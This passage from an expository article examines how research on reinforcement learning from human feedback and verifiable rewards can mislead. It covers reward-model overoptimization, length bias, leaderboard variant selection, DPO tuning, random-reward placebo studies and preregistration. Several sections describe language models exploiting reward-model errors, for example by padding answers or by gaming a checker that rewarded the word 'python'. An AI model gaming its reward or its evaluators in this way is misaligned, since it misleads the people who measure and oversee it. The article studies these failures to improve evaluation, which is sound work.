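where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from where they started. Singhal and colleagues used the settings that worked best according to the reward and the simulated annotators. The judge that scored the final model had therefore already helped to choose how to train it.

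A researcher could defend keeping the standard settings, tripling λ, or rescaling the reward during training. On WebGPT, tripling λ cut the average answer from 230 tokens (word fragments) to 120, and the resulting model won 45% of the judge's comparisons with the standard model. Rescaling cut the average to 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons. On RLCD, a dataset of computer-generated conversations, rescaling won only 41%.

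### Training against a stand-in for people

Every RLHF study also must choose which checkpoint to test. The reward model's score is the obvious guide because it is available throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether answers keep improving as that score rises.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies. They could compare the gold and proxy scores of any answer.

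The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They called this overoptimization. It also happened with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any further training. Writing d for the square root of KL, they fitted the gold score with two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

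The values of α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the highest gold score, 1.0, while picking the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms on their data, which is flexible analysis. For best-of-n sampling, however, they chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up on new results up to n = 60,000.

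A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the highest proxy score will tend to keep one of the last, possibly from well after the gold score peaked. Repeating the run with new seeds won't reveal the mistake, because the gold score should rise and fall in much the same way in each run against the same reward model. The researcher needs a separate measure, such as new human ratings of answers from several checkpoints. A drift penalty was no substitute in these experiments because it only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

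Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is selection bias. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, only a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score is real, just as only part of the lead of the best of 20 rewards is real. Such noise can slow the gold score's rise but can't make the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in those data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra words stop helping.

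Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the largest KL allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may do harm. More data help only slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter. Their theory treats training as picking the best of many normally distributed options with noisy information, which is also a fair description of a researcher picking the best of 20 rewards.

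In both experiments, the gold model defines what counts as a good answer, so neither can show the error that arises when human raters prefer answers that only look good.

### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came with longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer's length was to a target. The win rates in the table are against the starting model.

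| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Stack consists of technical questions whose answers are ranked by upvotes. On all three datasets, a formula that didn't use the content of the answers did about as well as a model trained on thousands of preferences.

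The 2% refers to the reward, not to the judge's verdicts, and a longer answer may well be more informative, so this doesn't mean that 98% of the improvement on WebGPT was fake. The judge didn't simply pick the longer answer either. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate on WebGPT was 48%, although those answers were longer than those from length-only training. They suspect that the drift penalty discouraged padding and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

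Evaluators responded by correcting for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added such a correction to AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a language model judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

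Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) took one model and varied only the length requested in its instructions. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A researcher could gain several percentage points by trying a few target lengths, without retraining.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena uses people as judges. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, and a chatbot that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

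In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the leaderboard and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any privately. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

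They simulated the effect by drawing variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and recording the highest score. A summary of findings in the paper gives an increase of about 100 points with 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points with 20 variants. They also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

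LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes these conclusions in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulated increase depends on the assumed spread of scores, and that Singh, Nan and colleagues picked that spread arbitrarily. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in their scores. It considers finding the best variant part of a benchmark's job. When LMArena simulated identical variants, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 52% of the time against an equally good model.

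LMArena is right that the two sources of variation need to be separated. The size of the bias also depends heavily on the number of votes. The two copies of the same model had error margins of roughly 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the 17-point gap between the copies could easily be due to chance. But with errors that large, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

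Votes cast after a model's release gradually remove this bias. LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. That works much like a confirmatory run, although the old votes still count. Readers still don't learn how the unpublished variants did. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena, in its initial reply, had skipped over this selective publication, which rewards companies for gaming the leaderboard and hides how consistently they build good models.

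New votes also can't correct for a model built to please the voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for human preference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it promised to add the publicly released version to the leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that when 70% of a model's fine-tuning data came from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result isn't evidence about how people would vote.

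The leaderboard still matters commercially. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI company uses it and that its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026.

### Equal tuning and other judges

In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the data and the way the model generates its answers. In some recent studies, researchers have tried to separate these effects by holding parts of the process constant.

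Most of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, each reported to improve on it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave the competing methods the same training procedure and tuned each over at least six values of a parameter called β and four learning rates. Many of the reported advantages disappeared, and no method clearly beat DPO. Methods that compare the two answers in a pair still tended to do better than methods that score each answer separately.

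The searches behind published scores can be fairly long. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried 7 settings for DPO and 12 for a rival called SimPO, then tested four more learning rates on the best two settings for each, for a total of 15 training runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. The choice of preference data also affects scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO training fixed and varied only the data, and a smaller, curated mixture beat larger datasets on a range of benchmarks.

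Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much tuning can affect DPO's results. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 rating points apart, while DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points. A badly tuned baseline could therefore look worse than no preference training.

They also found that choosing settings by their loss on held-out preference data, a common measure of fit, worked poorly. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst, the settings chosen this way averaged 0.62 on chat tests. The best learning rate for chat tests was five times lower than the best one for tests with fixed answers, such as science and math questions. A researcher who decides after training which kind of test matters can therefore end up with a different winner.

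The choice between two judges mattered less. Mahadik and colleagues had one judge from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family rank nine settings at each of five model sizes. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for all but the smallest model, where the correlation was −0.27. This is reassuring for researchers comparing settings of a reasonably large model, but two judges can agree because they share a bias.

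*How2Everything* (2026) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning remained when the judge changed. The researchers trained three models to write step-by-step instructions and scored them both with their own judge and with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the gain in points, with the percentage increase over the starting score in brackets.

| Model | Own judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
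|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 (44%) | 9.2 (34%) | 9.2 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 (26%) | 8.8 (27%) | 8.0 (40%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 (39%) | 11.1 (54%) | 6.8 (50%) |

The outside judges also found a gain in all six cases. The gain was smaller in points in five of the six, but larger in percentage terms in five of the six, because the outside judges had given the starting models lower scores. Even a researcher who reports every judge's results can still choose which comparison to emphasize.

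### When exploitation and selection add up

During training, a language model can exploit errors in its reward model, even if the researcher trains only once and reports the result regardless. The researcher can add to the problem by training with several reward models and keeping the one that leads to the answers the judge rates highest.

Exploiting the reward model's errors raises the final score only if the judge makes the same errors. If both overrate long answers, for example, padding raises the score and looks like an improvement. If only the reward model overrates them, padding won't help the score, and the researcher may notice the problem.

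Suppose a researcher trains with 20 reward models. The true improvement averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The judge also gives an average of 4 undeserved points for features such as length, again with a standard deviation of 2, and random error has a standard deviation of 1. If all three are independent and normally distributed, the measured gains have a standard deviation of 3, and the expected results are:

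| | One reward model, fixed in advance | Best of 20 by the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| True improvement | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Undeserved points from the judge | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Luck | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Measured gain | 9.0 | 14.6 |

The researcher's search produced 2.5 points of real improvement, but it also added 2.5 undeserved points to the 4 that exploitation would have added without the search. Retraining with fresh seeds and testing on new prompts would remove only the 0.6 points due to luck. To detect the other 6.5 undeserved points, the researcher would need a judge that doesn't share the reward model's bias.

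## Reasoning models and the random-reward test

Researchers seem not to need to choose a judge in mathematics, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. They still have many choices to make, and in 2025 several groups found that large gains in mathematical reasoning could have little to do with the reward.

### What remains to choose when a program checks the answers

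In a typical RLVR study, researchers start with a public language model and a set of problems with known answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, perhaps eight. The checker finds the final result in each one and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with its group:

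advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. After a few hundred steps, the researchers test the model on other problems, such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, or the 30 problems from one year of AIME, an American competition.

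The task metric is therefore almost the same rule as the reward, applied to new problems. But the checker is also a specification choice, because someone has to decide whether "1/2" is correct when the answer key has "0.5". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an audit of four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. The method used to extract the final answer from the text can by itself shift scores by up to 10 points.

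Checker errors matter less during training if they are random. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the right ones. The average learning signal then shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − a − b

A checker that rejects 40% of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one has a J of 0.6, so the model mostly learns more slowly. Errors that a model can exploit are much worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

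Researchers also choose the starting model, the training problems, the prompt, the maximum answer length and whether to give partial credit.

### Gains that shrank on retesting

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much a finished model's score depends on how researchers test it. They did not retrain any models, and their seeds fix only the random choices a model makes while writing its answers.

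| What they changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, another setting for randomness | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points for one model, none for another |

Much of this comes from small tests. On AIME, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The figure for clusters probably includes some luck too, because that model's scores varied so much between seeds that five averages of ten seeds each would differ by three to six points even on identical computers.

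Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one procedure, with ten seeds for the smaller tests and three for the larger ones. They gave each model the prompt format and sampling settings that suited it. The table shows some of the average scores. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and R1-Distill is a small Qwen model already trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

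| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| with Open-RS1 training | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| with FastCuRL training | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| with DeepScaleR training | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| with LIMR training | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| with Oat-Zero training | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
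| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| with Open Reasoner Zero training | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the methods applied to R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning worked much better on models that had not yet learned from a stronger one, though ordinary instruction tuning by Qwen's developers usually improved those models more. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating the instruction-tuned model on five of six tests.

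LIMR and Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but did not raise it on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older test. The newer problems may also have been too hard for these models, although DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each test.

This evidence about evaluation shows that some published gains came from lucky or mismatched tests, but it doesn't show how many rewards the developers had tried or whether a different reward would have done better.

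### A placebo for rewards

Researchers can find out how much of a gain comes from the reward by training the same model with a reward that contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Such a checker accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing on average.

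Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, from 49.4% to 70.8%. They also tried several other rewards on the same model.

| Reward for each answer | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Matches a deliberately wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Puts the result in the requested format | 13.8 points |

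Random rewards serve as a control here, like the placebo in a drug trial. Subtracting the gain they produce leaves 7.7 points for rewarding correct answers. A researcher who had invented the most-common-answer reward could have published a gain of 27.1 points, although random rewards account for all but 5.7 of them. The format reward would also have looked like a success, although it did worse than random rewards.

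Subtracting the placebo gain gives only a rough estimate, because the two rewards may improve the model in different ways. The gap also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Random rewards rarely worked outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues ran the same experiments on Llama models from Meta and on OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. These models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards.

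### The same gain without training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could gain almost as much without any training as it did from random rewards. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. A companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points, 2 fewer than random rewards did.

The starting score of 49.4% was therefore low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model with a better-suited setup. The model trained on random rewards scored 6.5 points above that figure, and the one trained on correct rewards scored 14.2 points above it. These comparisons are rough because the test procedures differed, but they suggest that both kinds of training partly corrected for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including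 *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to what it could do without that format.

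A better baseline doesn't explain how random rewards can improve a model at all, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code.

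If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. Experiments support part of this explanation. Rewarding the word "python" improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, while prompting for Python lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. Limiting the format reward to answers without Python eliminated its gain. But the gain from rewarding deliberately wrong answers survived the same restriction on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

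Shao and colleagues also proposed a reason why random rewards would strengthen habits. GRPO has a limit, called clipping, that stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than about 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping doesn't restrict increases for words that are already very likely. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although results varied a lot between seeds.

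Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with the same main settings and found almost the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. But that doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because a small push in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps while larger random ones cancel out. The conflicting accuracy results are harder to dismiss, though they are so noisy that either group could have reached its conclusion from a few unrepresentative runs.

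### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu, Zhang and colleagues think Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Neither model could complete any problem from LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model.

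This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. To test whether that explains the effect of random rewards, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made its performance collapse. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers it had already memorized.

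However, the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. Their answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the correct reward had to give partial credit for close answers. A model may also have fewer useful habits for training to strengthen on long arithmetic than on competition problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model and identified layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and correct after. This assumes that memorization caused the improvement, so the study can describe how recall might work but is weak evidence that recall caused the improvement.

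### Strong models and suitable tasks

The third explanation is that random rewards work when a model is already good at the task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, measured how good a model already was by how often it found at least one correct answer in several attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model on mathematics or logic puzzles. The table gives the change in score, in points, for five of their tests.

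| Test | Qwen, correct rewards | Qwen, random rewards | Llama, correct rewards | Llama, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +30.2 | +16.7 | +6.1 | −5.7 |
| Operation | +55.2 | +26.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 |
| Counterfactual | +62.4 | +13.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| SynLogic | +41.1 | +8.7 | +20.2 | −0.8 |
| BBH | +17.5 | −12.5 | +10.5 | −6.5 |

Operation and Counterfactual are sets of puzzles that both models could often solve within several attempts. Neither model showed signs of having seen the puzzles before, yet random rewards raised Qwen's scores. This contradicts the view that random rewards help only when a model has already seen the questions. Qwen also gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, which Wu, Wang and colleagues class as a weak task for it, so the gains weren't limited to tasks it was already good at.

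They argue that other surprising claims have the same limits. Researchers had reported that one training example could improve a model as much as a whole dataset, and that a model could learn from its wrong answers alone. Most of the evidence came from Qwen models solving math problems. On tasks the models found unfamiliar, these methods mostly failed, while ordinary training with correct rewards still worked. Two groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method by choosing different models and tasks.

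Chen and colleagues also favor model strength. A model that is usually right gives random rewards fewer wrong answers to reinforce. With n correct answers in a group of G, the learning signal that random rewards lose, compared with correct ones, is on average

n(G − n)/G

In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But losing less of the correct signal doesn't by itself make a model better, so the formula can't fully explain the gains. Chen and colleagues showed that a strong distilled Llama model improved with random rewards, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in an unclipped run before training broke down. They take this as evidence against contamination, but acknowledge that the models this Llama model came from showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result can't separate the two explanations.

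### Identical answers, different learners

If random rewards help strong models only because their answers are better, a weaker model should benefit equally from training on those same answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two versions of OLMo-2: one from the end of general pretraining, and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text.

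Each version wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. Both versions then trained on each set of answers, with the same random reward attached to each answer. Mao and colleagues ran each combination of version and answer set 16 times.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version that trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
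| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Both versions received the same answers and rewards, so answer quality can't explain the difference between them. Better answers did help, since both versions gained more from the later version's answers. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were newly generated.

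Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the answer format and the instruction to solve a math problem. The score of one version of OLMo-2 then rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with random rewards. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

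The best scores in the table call for some caution. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. The difference between learners is more convincing when the later version wrote the answers, because those gains don't depend on one run.

### What a new reward has to beat

These explanations are partly compatible. For example, a model could have learned the habit of writing code from leaked problems, and random rewards could then strengthen it. A researcher proposing a new reward needs to rule out the possibility that almost any reward would have worked, but doesn't need to establish which explanations are right.

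Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with random and format rewards and testing them on several kinds of model. They applied two published methods to model families other than Qwen. One method rewards the model's most common answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Shao and colleagues warn in the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* that large gains on Qwen can arise without any real improvement in capability.

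A paper that credits its gain to a new reward should include an arm trained on random rewards and results from a second model family. The random-reward arm shows how much the model improves without useful feedback, and the second family shows whether the new reward depends on behavior specific to one model. If the new reward fails on the second family, the paper should also test rewards for correct answers there, because a model that can't learn from those is a poor test of any other reward.

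One random-reward run may not be enough as a control. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 version on random rewards in the usual way, with the model writing new answers as it learned, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. A researcher who ran the control once would have had about an even chance of missing that effect. The control also needs the same prompt, number of steps and choice of checkpoint as the run with the new reward.

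### Tuning the rival instead

A random-reward arm doesn't protect against unequal tuning. Chaudhry (2026) addressed this in *Is It RL or Data?* by reversing the usual imbalance. The study compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that has a model write many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry asked whether GRPO's advantage comes from the method itself or from the problems it effectively learns from.

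Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same small sets of counting problems, with the same checker. The simpler method got 27 tuning runs, nine for each of three problem sets, and Chaudhry kept the settings that scored best on validation problems. GRPO got no tuning and used a recipe from an earlier paper, with small changes. Each final comparison used three seeds per method.

On the main comparison, GRPO scored 77.8% and the tuned rival 66.9%, a lead of 10.9 points with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.1. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so the rival hadn't improved on this measure. GRPO's answers ran past the length limit more often, and overlong answers counted as wrong. Even if every overlong answer from the rival had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. On harder problems than those in training, the lead was 3 points and could have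 been due to chance.

Extra tuning for the favored method can't explain this lead, although it could in the earlier hypothetical comparison of robot arms. But other researchers had already done some tuning of GRPO when they developed its recipe on the same kind of task. The result also covers only one model and one artificial task.

Both methods used the same checker, so comparing them tests the training methods rather than the rewards. Chaudhry also ran GRPO with other rewards, using one seed for each. Correct rewards gave 78.7%, format rewards 63.7% and random rewards 47.7%. The random-reward score was almost 20 points below the untrained model's, whereas random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. The leaked-question explanation would predict no gain here because the problems were new, and the clipping explanation would predict none because the recipe made only one update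 per batch, which keeps clipping from taking effect.

Chaudhry had registered three comparisons, with predictions and a criterion for success, before any training. One prediction was that the simpler method would do better on problems the model solved only some of the time, but it did 2.7 points worse. GRPO had also sampled more answers than its rival in the main comparison. Two further comparisons with equal numbers of answers gave leads of 8.4 and 9.2 points, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results and labeled them post hoc.

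## What preregistration has achieved where it was tried

Chaudhry's study is an example of preregistration, a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist. Most of the evidence on whether preregistration prevents false positives comes from psychology and economics, where researchers adopted it in the 2010s.

In the strictest version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before anyone collects data. It then publishes the results however they turn out, as long as the researchers followed the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

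### How often studies support their hypotheses

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A rough calculation shows which figure is more believable. If a share π of the hypotheses that researchers test is true, and each study reports one test at the 5% level, then

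share of positive results = π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05

where power is the chance that a study detects a true effect. If half the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, the share is 42.5%, close to the figure for registered reports. A share of 96% would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to detect its effect. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers p-hack or journals turn down negative results. Registered reports guard against both, and Scheel and colleagues consider both plausible explanations.

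Ordinary preregistration, which comes with no promise of publication, seems to make less difference. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference was in sample size, which averaged 960 with preregistration and 537 without.

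That comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Its 99% confidence interval allows for a share of positive results among preregistered studies anywhere from about 55% to 79%. The researchers also counted only planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies but every main result in the others, because ordinary papers often don't make clear which hypotheses were planned in advance.

Larger samples could also hide a benefit of preregistration. Suppose 60% of hypotheses are true. Without preregistration, studies detect 50% of true effects and p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 25%, so 40% of results are positive. With preregistration, the false-positive rate falls to 5%, but larger samples let studies detect 65% of true effects, so 41% of results are positive. Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size, so larger samples probably aren't the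 main explanation.

Most scientists think parapsychology has no true effects to find, which makes it an unusual test case for preregistration. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on a parapsychology registry with unregistered ones from the same period. In the registered studies, 16% of outcomes were significant, compared with 46.6% in the unregistered ones. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% should be significant by chance. The rate in the registered studies was about three times that, so some flexibility may have remained.

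*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative, which goes against some researchers' worry that fixed plans make research dull.

### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

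Preregistration can limit only the choices that the plan mentions. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomized trials in leading economics journals. If researchers p-hack or journals favor significant results, too many results should fall just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it.

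For 83 of the papers, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended. Economists can register a trial by filling in a few fields about it, and only 44 of the 83 papers had a detailed analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that registration alone reduced the excess of barely significant results, but papers with an analysis plan had a smaller excess around the 5% threshold.

Even a detailed plan has little effect if researchers depart from it without saying so. Van den Akker and colleagues also compared 300 preregistrations with the papers that followed. They found inconsistencies in basics such as outcome measures, data collection and statistical models, which the papers often did not report. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier study of preregistered survey experiments, in which about 40% of the papers left out an experimental condition and about 70% left out an outcome.

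Researchers may also fail to notice that they are making a choice. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) describes an observer of a Dutch clinical trial who saw the team make decisions without considering any alternative. The team could not have put those decisions in a plan. Someone training a robot arm might register the reward function and the number of seeds but never think to say how they will handle runs that crash.

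### Who chooses to preregister

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so none can show that preregistration caused the differences. Researchers who volunteer to preregister may already be more careful, and they may do it only for certain hypotheses. If psychologists choose registered reports when they doubt an effect or want to recheck a disputed one, these reports will contain fewer positive results even if the format does nothing to prevent p-hacking. In the formula above, lowering π from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the positive share from 42.5% to 27.5%.

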